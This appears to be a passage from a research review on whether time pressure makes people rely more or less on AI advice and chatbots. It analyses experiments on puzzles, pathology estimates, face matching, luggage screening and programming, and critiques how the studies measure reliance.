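Suppose a correct answer gains *g*, a wrong answer loses *c*, and an unanswered question counts for nothing. Accepting everything then yields 48*g* − 12*c*, and checking everything yields 18.4*g* − 1.6*c*. Accepting is better unless a wrong answer loses more than about 2.85 times what a correct answer gains. If *c* equals *g*, accepting yields 36*g* and checking yields 16.8*g*. If *c* is five times *g*, accepting loses 12*g*, while checking gains 10.4*g*.

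Now suppose she has an hour. She can check all 60 answers and get 55.2 right and 4.8 wrong, which is more right and fewer wrong than if she accepted the AI's answers. Her skill, her trust in the AI and the AI's accuracy are the same, but the best strategy is different. Relying more on AI under time pressure can therefore be rational, even though it lets more errors through.

People can also be too careful when time is short. *When time is money* describes experiments in which taking longer over a decision had an opportunity cost. Participants generally adapted well, but under this pressure their expected payoff was lower when their goal was to be accurate than when it was to save effort.

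However, the argument for accepting depends on assumptions that may not hold. One is that the time saved is useful. If the office worker has only one report to write and nothing else to do before it is due, sending it unchecked gains her only a few spare minutes. It also matters who is harmed by mistakes. A sales representative with a daily quota benefits from working faster, but his errors may harm his customers, so a choice that is rational for him could be bad overall.

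She also has to know roughly how accurate the AI is. In the example, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, accepting is better only if the AI is right more than 64 percent of the time. People can easily misjudge this. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate, but only 58 percent of the predictions they saw in the main part of the experiment were right. Someone who believed the stated figure could calculate sensibly and still choose the wrong strategy.

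Finally, she doesn't have to treat every answer the same way. Suppose the AI is right 95 percent of the time on 45 of the questions and 35 percent of the time on the other 15, which still averages 80 percent. If she can tell these groups apart, she can accept the 45 answers in 15 minutes and use the last 5 minutes to check five of the others. If she is still 92 percent accurate when she checks, she gets about 47 answers right and fewer than 3 wrong. Accepting everything would get her only slightly more correct answers, with over four times as many errors. That is hard to justify if she has a good idea of where the AI is likely to fail.

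Rastogi and colleagues similarly argue for allocating time according to the AI's confidence. They prove that, under certain assumptions, people should spend as long as possible on the cases where the AI is least confident and as little as possible on the rest. In a second experiment, this policy helped people reject wrong predictions that the AI had made with low confidence, particularly when they could see how confident it was. But overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. The policy also depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. If a chatbot presents wrong answers confidently, its users have little basis for deciding which answers need more time.

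### When a deadline could reduce the use of AI

Using a chatbot can be slow, though we have mostly assumed otherwise so far. The user has to write a prompt, wait for the reply and read it. If these steps take 15, 5 and 15 seconds, asking the chatbot takes 35 seconds, even if the user doesn't check the answer. If the user could solve the puzzle unaided in 30 seconds, asking is slower. A person with a 30-second limit would do better to work alone or guess.

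Researchers saw something similar with an earlier kind of automation. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) analysed a simulation in which people flew a helicopter while typing commands to four others. The designers expected them to switch on the autopilot before typing and take back control afterwards. But setting up the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and typing a set of commands took only 5 to 15. Some commands were also too urgent to delay.

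None of the five people who flew alone used the autopilot as the designers had expected. Two left it on almost all the time, one hardly used it, and two switched it on and off for reasons unrelated to typing. Kirlik argues that many of them may have been right, because setting up the autopilot could take more time than it saved. The autopilot also flew more slowly than a person could and used more fuel, so setup time may not have been the only reason for their choices.

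The two people who left the autopilot on avoided setting it up repeatedly, and chatbot users may do the same. If the office worker has already uploaded her price lists, asking another question may take only a few seconds, but if she still has to find the files, she may not bother with the chatbot. A tight deadline might therefore stop people from starting to use a chatbot without stopping those who have already started.

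Chatbot use could first rise and then fall as deadlines get shorter. With an hour to choose a supplier, an office worker can compare the options herself and use a chatbot for the sums. With ten minutes, she may hand over the whole comparison. With one minute, she may choose last year's supplier without consulting the chatbot. Researchers who compared only the hour with the minute might wrongly conclude that time pressure always discourages people from using AI.

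Time pressure is less likely to reduce AI use when the AI's recommendation appears automatically, because people don't have to spend time asking for it. They may still ignore it, though. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people saw the AI's recommendation only after making their own decision. Time pressure could increase or decrease their reliance on the AI, depending on the task and on when in the process the pressure began. A chatbot may also affect rushed people differently if they have it from the start than if they get it after working alone. Researchers therefore need to vary both the deadline and when people get access, as *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) does.

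## Do rushed people follow AI recommendations more?

Rushed people often give an AI's recommendation more weight, but experiments have not consistently found that they accept more of its mistakes. In these experiments, the AI automatically shows one recommendation for each decision, so a deadline can affect only how people use the recommendation.

### Advice before or after a first decision

The clearest evidence that time pressure raises overreliance comes from the second alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues. In it, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either with or without timers. Some saw the AI's recommendation with each puzzle (AI-before), and others saw it only after choosing a medicine themselves (AI-after). A mixed group got AI-before, AI-after or no help at random on each puzzle, and a smaller group never had AI. Each recommendation came with a short reason,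 such as a symptom that pointed to that medicine.

| | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers | Seconds per puzzle without timers | Seconds per puzzle with timers | Overreliance without timers | Overreliance with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI-before | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| AI-after | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

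*Accuracy gives full marks for the best medicine and half marks for a correct but inferior one. Overreliance covers both inferior and wrong recommendations.*

Overreliance on AI-before rose by 18 points under time pressure, a statistically significant increase (*p* = 0.008). Overreliance on AI-after rose by 8 points, which Swaroop and colleagues call marginal. Rushed people overrelied significantly more on AI-before than on AI-after, but people without timers did not.

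The 10-point difference between the rises could easily be chance, given the wide margins of error, and the researchers do not report a direct test of it. The difference is therefore weak evidence that making a first decision protects people from the effects of hurry.

Accuracy with AI-before fell by only 3 points, even though overreliance rose by 18 points. The AI gave flawed advice on 40 percent of the puzzles, so this rise added about 7 flawed answers per 100 puzzles. Some of these were inferior medicines that still earned half marks, and rushed people may also have followed the AI more often when it was right.

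People without AI were 15 points less accurate under time pressure, although this figure is imprecise because each unaided group had only about 20 people. If the results are taken at face value, AI-before improved accuracy by 11 points without timers and 23 points with them. Time pressure therefore made the AI more useful to people, even though it also made them overrely on it more.

Rushed people also got more done. At the average speeds in the table, someone with AI-before would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with timers and 16 without. With timers, she would follow about 7 flawed recommendations instead of 2 or 3, but score about 22 marks instead of 12. With AI-after and timers, she would finish about 22 puzzles, score 17 marks and follow 4 flawed recommendations. AI-before is the better choice if only the total score matters, as it did for these participants, who were each paid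 $7, with a $3 bonus for the top scorer in each condition, but it could be the worse choice for a doctor whose mistakes harm patients.

The results were weaker in the first experiment, where 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. Overreliance on AI-before was 56 percent in timed blocks and 51 percent in untimed ones, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). But people kept hurrying in the untimed blocks. With AI-before, they took 48 seconds per puzzle and their overreliance was 51 percent, compared with 76 seconds and 41 percent for people in the second experiment who never saw a timer. Comparing the two experiments is rough, but it suggests that the first one underestimated the effect of time pressure.

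People may also rely more on AI when they get it only some of the time. Without timers, members of the mixed group overrelied on AI-before more than people who had it on every puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues did not find this effect under time pressure. They suggest that people with a deadline already rely so heavily on the advice that making it scarce doesn't increase their reliance further.

### Differences between people

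In both experiments, people who followed more of the AI's flawed advice in the first half tended to do so in the second. Swaroop and colleagues split the second experiment's participants into a more reliant half and a less reliant half. With or without timers, the less reliant half were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without AI. When rushed, the more reliant half did better than people without AI but no better than the AI alone.

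This is partly true by definition, because people who copy fewer flawed recommendations will usually score higher. However, the pattern largely held when the researchers grouped people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and measured their accuracy in the last ten.

Short questionnaires on personality and need for cognition did not reliably predict who would overrely, so an assistant that adapts to its users might do better to use how they handle its first few recommendations. Exploratory results from the mixed group suggest it could use AI-after for more reliant people and AI-before for the rest. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more reliant people scored about 55 percent with AI-before and 70 percent with AI-after. The less reliant people were about as accurate either way, but AI-after slowed them down. These comparisons involve a fraction of one group, so another experiment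 should test them before anyone designs a product around them.

### Time to look and time to reconsider

People who see advice after making a first decision can be rushed while working out their own answer or while deciding whether to change it. Cao, Gomez and Huang varied the time pressure at each stage separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), using tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating quantities. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task. But people were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time for the final decision.

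This seems to conflict with the alien experiments, but Swaroop and colleagues put time pressure on both stages of AI-after. If hurrying the first stage increases reliance and hurrying the second reduces it, the two effects may have partly cancelled out. The researchers did not vary the stages separately, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of unfamiliar faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether the two photos showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, people gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. The time limit applied only to viewing the faces, so people could take as long as they liked over both answers. The system judged 92.3 percent of the pairs correctly,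 and the researchers told participants so.

People changed their answer on 17.7 percent of pairs after a 2-second look and 14.8 percent after a 10-second look. Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the system under time pressure. They also note that a shorter look made people's first answers worse, so those answers differed from the system's more often and people had more chances to switch.

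Based on a rough calculation from the reported accuracies, the system seems to have contradicted people's first answers on about 36 percent of pairs in the 2-second condition and 32 percent in the 10-second condition. People adopted the system's answer in a little under half of these cases in both conditions, so they seem to have been about as willing to defer after a short look as after a long one.

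Deferring to the system's verdict raised participants' accuracy from about 63 to 78 percent after a 2-second look, and from about 68 to 80 percent after a 10-second look. Accepting every verdict would have made them 92.3 percent accurate, so in this task they relied on the system too little, even when rushed.

The results are less clear for pairs the system got wrong. On those pairs, seeing its verdict cut the share of correct answers by 44 percent after a 2-second look, 45 percent after 5 seconds and 31 percent after 10 seconds. This roughly fits the idea that time pressure makes people accept more errors, but the difference between time limits was not statistically significant. Each person saw only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with an easier set of faces, also found a difference in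 the expected direction, but it was not significant either.

People were more likely to switch to the system's answer when they were unsure of their own, but being unsure did not help them tell good advice from bad. When they called their first answer a guess, they switched 30 percent of the time if the system was right and 33 percent if it was wrong. When they felt sure, they switched about 7 percent of the time in both cases.

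### How often experts adopt errors, and how far advice moves them

An AI can influence a person's judgement without changing a right answer into a wrong one. Tasks with numerical answers let researchers measure both effects. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. Two later papers analyse the same experiment in other ways, so the three papers count as one piece of evidence about time pressure.

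The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in images of tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need such estimates because some genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA. The experts first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real program that was accurate on about half of the images. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown and blurred shortly before time ran out, though the experts could still answer late.

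The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25 percent, the threshold for one type of DNA test. They counted an error as adopted if the expert had been right alone but was wrong after seeing wrong advice. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7 percent in each case. Both totals include images on which the AI was right, so experts adopted more than 7 percent of the AI's actual errors.

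When experts did adopt an error, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe but no more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak because it comes from 19 cases in each condition and the size of the errors varied widely.

The researchers also measured how strongly the advice influenced people, using all the estimates:

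reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

A reliance score of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that she adopted its estimate. If she estimated 40 percent alone, the AI estimated 60 and her final estimate was 50, the score is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average score was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The difference was statistically significant but small. In the example, it would mean moving 11 points towards the AI's estimate instead of about 10.

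The formula is flawed because it ignores whether an estimate moves toward or away from the AI's. An expert who moved from 40 to 20 when the AI's estimate was 60 would score 0.33 instead of 0. If rushed people give less consistent estimates, they could score higher without relying more on the AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this flaw in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They also used a method that accounts for direction, predicting each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

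This is better evidence that time pressure moved experts towards the AI's recommendations. But experts' rushed first estimates also predict less accurately what they would say two weeks later, so part of the change may come from less consistent judgement rather than greater deference to the AI.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025) analysed cases in which the expert and the AI were wrong in the same direction. Experts tended to accept advice more when it was close to their own mistaken estimates, but this tendency was weaker under time pressure, where the researchers had expected it to be stronger. For each extra point between the AI's estimate and the expert's own, the expert's final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points with it. The researchers suggest that under pressure, a general tendency to follow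 the AI may overshadow experts' preference for advice that agrees with their own view.

However, the weaker link could be the same increase in reliance measured another way. An expert who always moved 35 percent of the way towards the AI's estimate would end up 65 percent of the original distance from it, and one who always moved 44 percent would end up 56 percent of that distance away. A second analysis in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* shows that experts gave more weight to advice close to their own estimates, but it combines timed and untimed images, so it doesn't show whether time pressure changed that preference.

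The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. However, it also led to more decisions on the wrong side of the 25 percent threshold. Experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 estimates, and these switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38.

### Luggage, unmanned vehicles and drones

In experiments done well before today's chatbots, Rice and others found that people under extreme time pressure complied more with an automated aid's advice. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) explain in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* that this could make people more accurate under pressure if the aid is better at the task than they are.

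Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. Time pressure reduced the performance of people without the aid. It also reduced the performance of people with the aid when the advice came before the inspection, but not when it came afterwards. In most cases, people using the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone.

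These results are about performance, not reliance. A rushed screener who follows good advice more often but searches the bag less carefully may do no better overall. This difference may explain why later researchers cite the study for opposite conclusions. Rosbach and colleagues list it as evidence that time pressure reduces reliance, while others cite it to support the view that pressure increases overreliance.

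In the 2021 experiment, 45 people searched each X-ray through a small window that they moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the bag each person looked at. With 5 seconds instead of 10, people detected threats less well and searched less of the bags that contained no weapon. The aid made performance worse overall, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to its only moderate reliability. It was right 85 percent of the time and gave eight false alarms for every weapon it missed.

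Of two military-themed experiments relevant to hurried decisions, only one measured whether people caught the AI's errors. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25, according to Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. This agrees with the alien-medicine result.

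Salatino and colleagues asked 36 military cadets and officers to act as drone operators and decide within 4 or 15 seconds whether to attack. In some blocks, an AI gave a recommendation after participants had read the scenario. The researchers expected time pressure to increase reliance on the AI, but they report only how often participants attacked and how responsible they felt, not how often participants agreed with the AI. The only difference they report in attack rates is between types of scenario. For example, participants attacked in about 96 percent of cases where an attack was clearly justified and 60 percent of those that posed a moral dilemma.

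On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 69.1 with AI and 75.2 without it. They also gave lower ratings when they had 4 seconds (70.8) than when they had 15 (73.3). Salatino and colleagues think this second difference supports the idea that time pressure leads to overreliance. But the comparison includes decisions made without AI, and people may feel less responsible simply because they had little time to think. The experiment is evidence that both hurry and AI can reduce people's sense of responsibility, but it doesn't show that rushed people follow AI more.

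### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from which step the researchers rushed. With AI-before, the AI's answer is already on the screen when the clock starts, so accepting it is the quickest way to finish. If people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, keeping it is quickest. Someone who has already chosen a supplier, and has one minute left when the chatbot recommends the other, may well stay with her choice. If rushed people tend to choose whichever answer takes less work, time pressure should increase reliance on the AI in the first case and reduce it in the second. This would explain the results of both Swaroop and colleagues and Cao and colleagues.

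Less time before the first answer, by contrast, makes that answer worse, which leaves more errors for the AI to correct, as in the face-matching experiment. People may then follow the AI more often without becoming any less careful. To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to rush each step separately in the same task and record how often people switch when the AI disagrees with them.

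Extra time helps people catch errors only if the task lets them use it to check. The alien puzzles showed every symptom and rule on the screen, so someone with another 30 seconds could work out whether the AI was right. In the face-matching experiment, the photos had disappeared by the time the verdict arrived, so nobody could look again, however long they took. Without a countdown, the pathologists could study the image for longer, but counting the cells by hand would have taken too long, so they still estimated by eye.

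The AI's error rate affects how much people should rely on it and whether an experiment can detect a change in that reliance. If 40 percent of recommendations are flawed, each participant sees enough of them to reveal a change in behaviour. In each part of the face-matching experiment, the AI was wrong in only two of 26 decisions, so even a large increase in accepted errors might not have shown up. Relying more on an AI can also help or harm, depending on the system. People would have been more accurate if they had followed the facial recognition system more, but the luggage aid was too unreliable to help, even though it was right 85 percent of the time.

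Pay and explanations may also affect how rushed people use AI advice. When researchers asked people to identify spam reviews under time limits and financial incentives, their use of the advice depended on the combination of pressure and explanation. Results from participants who lose nothing by being wrong may therefore not apply at work, where a deadline often comes with a penalty for mistakes.

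Expertise could also explain some of the differences, but there is less evidence for this. Among the pathology experts, each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15 years, was associated with a reliance score about 0.06 lower, which is as large as the average effect of the countdown. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied slightly less on the AI. But only two of the 28 experts had under five years of experience, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether experience made people less sensitive to time pressure. A fair test would give novices and experts the same images, advice and countdown.

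## Do rushed people hand more work to a chatbot?

Chatbot users have to ask for help, so a deadline can change how often they ask and how much of the task they hand over. In a puzzle experiment, people with a 30-second limit consulted a chatbot about as often as people with no limit. In a programming experiment, developers with less time took about as many steps with AI as those with more time, but they seem to have handed over more work at each step.

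### Puzzles with a 30-second limit

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave added a timer to their puzzles with planted errors. They recruited 485 people, 138 through a university laboratory and 347 online, and randomly gave 228 of them a 30-second countdown on each puzzle. The other 257 had no time limit. Everyone could consult the chatbot on all but one of the puzzles.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
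|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its right answers | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved puzzles with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

*The second and third rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.*

Rushed people consulted the chatbot slightly less often than people with no time limit and copied its errors slightly less often, although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance on it by suppressing deliberation. If people consulted the chatbot equally often whether it was right or wrong, those with no limit adopted about 40 of every 100 wrong answers they could have received (0.539 × 0.746), and rushed people adopted about 36. Comparing these combined figures is fairer than comparing the share of errors people copied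 after consulting the chatbot, because the timer may have changed who consulted it.

The largest change was in how often people followed the chatbot's right answers, which fell by 13 points. This is odd, because copying an answer is a quick way to finish. Some people may have opened the chat and run out of time before entering the answer, but that should also have reduced how often they followed wrong answers, which hardly changed. The difference between the changes for right and wrong answers was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10), so it may be due to chance.

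One possible reason the deadline did not send more people to the chatbot is that asking took too much of the 30 seconds. A visible countdown may also have countered the tendency Yu and colleagues found to overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. Or the timer may have pushed some people towards the chatbot and put others off, leaving the average about the same.

### Fewer corrections, but little extra copying

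Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude from their pooled analysis of all three experiments that time pressure increased cognitive surrender. This analysis covers only cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

| Response to a wrong answer | No timer or payment | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it | about 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and solved the puzzle | about 18% | 6.2% |
| Rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong | about 6% | 13.8% |

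*Figures in the middle column, and the 80 percent, follow from the other shares and changes that Shaw and Nave report.*

One study found that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender (odds ratio 3.19, 95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). This figure compares copying the chatbot's wrong answers only with successfully correcting them. People copied about four wrong answers for every one they corrected without the timer, and about 13 with it. The ratio tripled mainly because corrections became rare, while copying rose by only about 4 percentage points.

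Press accounts can easily mislead on this question. Ars Technica's *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) accurately reports that the timer reduced people's tendency to correct the faulty AI by 12 percentage points, but readers could wrongly conclude that people copied 12 points more of its errors. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, writes that reliance "remained strong" under the time limit, which is closer to the results.

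Shaw and Nave suggest that when time is short, people are less likely to notice a conflict that would make them deliberate. The table gives only weak support for this. People rejected about 24 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers without the timer and 20 percent with it, so they seem to have doubted it only slightly less often when rushed. But about three-quarters of the people who rejected a wrong answer without the timer went on to solve the puzzle, compared with less than a third of those with it. Rushed people also solved fewer puzzles without the chatbot, so many may have suspected an error but lacked the time to fix it.

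However, the 80 percent in the pooled analysis doesn't match the 72.3 percent that Shaw and Nave report for rushed people in the experiment. The two analyses may treat missed deadlines differently. If about a tenth of these cases ended without an answer, leaving them out would raise 72 percent to 80. In that case, people who answered in time may have copied errors slightly more often than people with no time limit. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a small increase in copying, but it is not good evidence for a large one.

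### Does a chatbot soften the effect of a deadline?

Shaw and Nave also claim that the chatbot can "buffer" people against time pressure when it is right. Their evidence is a comparison of 315 frequent users, who consulted the chatbot at least twice, with 170 rare users, who consulted it once or never. When the chatbot was right, frequent users solved 80.0 percent of the puzzles without a time limit and 71.3 percent with one, a fall of about 9 points. The rate for rare users fell by about 18 points, from 51.5 to 34.0 percent.

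The claim is correct if it means that good advice helps rushed people. When the chatbot was correct, frequent users with a timer did far better than rushed people without a chatbot, and also better than people who worked alone with no time limit. But when the chatbot was wrong, frequent users solved only 20.4 percent of the puzzles if they had no timer and 12.1 percent if they had one.

Whether good advice reduces the accuracy people lose to a deadline is much less clear. In the pooled analysis, which includes everyone who had access to the chatbot, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when the chatbot was right and when people had no chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because the untimed group includes people from the other two experiments. But the result was similar in the second experiment alone, where time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.0 points with the chatbot available,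 averaged over right and wrong advice, and by 14.3 points without it.

Frequent users may have lost less accuracy because of their own traits rather than the chatbot's help. They chose how often to consult it, and they trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less than rare users did. The timer could also have changed who counted as a frequent user. For example, a slow typist who is bad at puzzles might consult the chatbot four times with no time limit but only once with a 30-second limit. He would then count as a rare user, which would lower that group's average under time pressure and raise the frequent users' average, even if the chatbot did nothing to reduce the effect of time pressure.

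Shaw and Nave counted a missed deadline as an error even if the chatbot had already given the right answer, so the chatbot might have protected people's accuracy better if they had had a few more seconds to type. But a late answer is often useless at work too, so this scoring is a reasonable measure of what people can get done by a deadline.

### Developers with one hour or four

People have little time to divide up a task in thirty seconds. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied much longer tasks. They hired 40 experienced freelance developers in the United States to build small web applications, such as a work-break timer or a recipe finder. Half had one hour and half had four, and they could use any AI tools they liked. Most used Claude or ChatGPT.

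Software recorded the developers' keystrokes, mouse actions and screens. Language models turned each recording into a list of steps, such as editing a page's layout or testing a button, and identified the steps that involved AI. For each of these, a model then estimated the steps that an average developer would have taken to achieve the same thing without AI. The offloading score is the share of steps that AI saved:

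offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

Here *n* is the number of steps the developer took, and *m* is the estimated number they would have taken without AI. Suppose a developer takes 8 steps alone and 3 with AI, and the work done in those 3 would have taken 12 steps without it. Then *n* is 8 + 3 = 11, *m* is 8 + 12 = 20, and the score is (20 − 11) ÷ 20 = 0.45.

Developers with one hour scored 0.451 on average, compared with 0.308 for those with four hours (*p* = 0.018), and the one-hour average was higher on all four applications. Yet the two groups took almost the same number of steps with AI (17 with one hour and 18 with four). Those with one hour took fewer steps of their own (132 compared with 157), though the difference in total steps could be due to chance.

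Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6 percent of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9 percent for those with four hours. They more often asked AI to carry out part of the work and less often used it for planning. Developers with four hours were more likely to leave its output unused (22.8 percent against 15.6 percent). However, Padmakumar and colleagues counted output as unused whenever later steps showed no clear trace of it, so some developers may have read it and learned from it.

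Developers rated the mental demand almost the same with one hour (3.63 out of 7) as with four (3.56). They may have handed enough work to the AI to keep the demand steady, or a single rating at the end may have been too crude to show a difference. The survey had no question about how rushed they felt, so there is no direct evidence that the one-hour limit put them under much pressure.

### What the offloading score can show

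Padmakumar and colleagues assumed, citing earlier experiments, that time pressure increases reliance on AI. They used the two time limits to test their measure, not that assumption. They took the higher offloading score with one hour as evidence that the score works, and the lack of significant differences in other measures, such as the number of interactions with AI, as evidence that those measures are less sensitive.

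Citing the result as proof of the assumption behind it would be circular. But the difference between the groups is still informative, because the developers were randomly assigned and the score could have come out the same in both. The difference could reflect greater reliance or something else.

A developer's score can rise even if she hands nothing more to AI. Suppose the developer in the example above is short of time and skips four of her own steps, such as testing the application on a phone. She now takes 7 steps instead of 11, and *m* falls from 20 to 16, so her score rises from 0.45 to 0.56. The average numbers of steps suggest that skipped steps explain only a small part of the gap. If developers with four hours had taken 25 fewer steps of their own and used AI in the same way, their score would have risen from about 0.31 to 0.34. The rest of the gap would have to come from handing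 over larger pieces of work at a time. This estimate is rough because it uses group averages and the amount of work varied between developers.

The estimates of unaided work may also be too high. In one example, a developer accepted AI changes that made a page fit small screens. The model replaced this step with nine unaided ones, including running automated tests and saving the changes with a descriptive note. A developer with an hour left might have skipped both. If so, the score overstates how much work AI saved, particularly for people who accept large changes in one go. When Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 of the developers to rate examples from their own recordings, the developers gave more than 85 percent of the unaided steps at least 3 out of 5 for plausibility. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and the developers might not have taken every step they found plausible.

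A high score also doesn't show that someone relied on AI too much, since the researchers planted no errors. They asked each developer ten questions about how the finished application worked, and developers with higher scores gave slightly worse answers (a correlation of −0.15). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out a group with fairly high scores and good understanding, but removing people who don't fit a pattern usually makes it look stronger.

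Five of the 11 developers in that group said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning the work with it in a long exchange. Among seven developers with high scores and poor understanding, four said they could have done the work themselves but used AI out of habit or to save time. In follow-up interviews, some did not know that their application included certain features. The groups are small and the analysis combines both time limits, so it doesn't show whether the deadline reduced developers' understanding of their code.

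### Why puzzles and programming may differ

In both experiments, a shorter deadline made little difference to how often people used AI, so the results conflict less than they first seem to. Puzzle solvers could ask for only one short answer at a time, but developers could ask for anything from a single line of code to a whole feature. A deadline could change the size of developers' requests without changing the number.

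Similarly, the office worker might send several prompts about separate totals when she has an hour, but only one, asking for the entire recommendation, when she has ten minutes. Someone who counted her prompts would wrongly conclude that she relied on AI less when she was rushed.

AI can also save far more time on a long task. A prompt that produces a working feature might save a developer 20 minutes. Spending half a minute writing a prompt would use up the whole time limit for a puzzle, but less than 1 percent of an hour. The developers also used tools they had chosen, while the puzzle solvers had to use a chat window built into a survey.

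Finally, the experiments tested different decisions. Padmakumar and colleagues excluded and replaced four participants for unusual behaviour, which included not using AI at all. Their results therefore concern how much work AI users hand over, and can't show whether a deadline makes people start using AI. To compare the two decisions properly, researchers would need to give people short and long tasks with the same chatbot, set several deadlines for each, and record the number of requests and the amount of work in them.

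### How fast the AI answers

If people avoid a chatbot when asking takes too long, a faster one should attract more use. Thum and Papenmeier (2025), in *Cognitive Offloading in the Age of AI*, tested this with 198 people and a simulated chatbot that typed its answers either quickly or slowly. Participants solved arithmetic problems in three blocks. They had to work alone in one, use the chatbot in another, and could choose in the third.

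In *Cognitive Offloading with Generative AI*, by Papenmeier, Thum and colleagues, people solved arithmetic word problems and could use a chatbot that was either fast or slow. People with the fast bot relied on it more. Those who were better at maths relied on the bot less, but the effect of its speed did not differ significantly with maths ability. Many adults can solve such problems in their heads, so participants had a quick alternative to waiting for the slow bot.

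This fits the idea that people weigh the time a chatbot takes against the time they would need alone. It also suggests the puzzle experiment might have turned out differently with a faster chatbot. But Thum and Papenmeier varied the bot's speed rather than the time available, so their experiment doesn't show how a deadline would change the choice.

A chatbot's speed seems to matter less when the work takes longer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, such as inventing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. The chatbot took about 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each reply, depending on the group, and then wrote at the same speed for everyone. The wait did not significantly affect how many prompts people sent, how often they copied the output,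 or how they rated their workload.

Participants sent an average of five or six prompts over the three tasks, so waiting 20 seconds per prompt instead of 2 added only about 100 seconds to a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. The instructions also told participants that they would do the tasks with an AI assistant, so few may have considered working without it. For both reasons, the results are compatible with those for arithmetic.

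The wait did affect what people thought of the answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated the chatbot's thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2-second waits and about 6.1 after longer ones. They also found it more useful with a 9-second wait than with a 2-second one, though its trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, although the program was only holding back the reply until the set time had passed.

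A slow reply could therefore impress people more without being any better. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the delay changed how carefully people examined the reply. Only five people said they had used the delay productively, for example to plan their next question or reread the instructions.

Wen Yin, one of the researchers, points out in Washington Square News (2026) that the participants were not under time pressure. With a 30-second limit, for example, a 20-second wait would leave only 10 seconds to type the question, read the reply and enter an answer. Many people would probably give up on the chatbot, and those who waited would have almost no time to check its reply.

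## When does starting with a chatbot help, and when does it harm?

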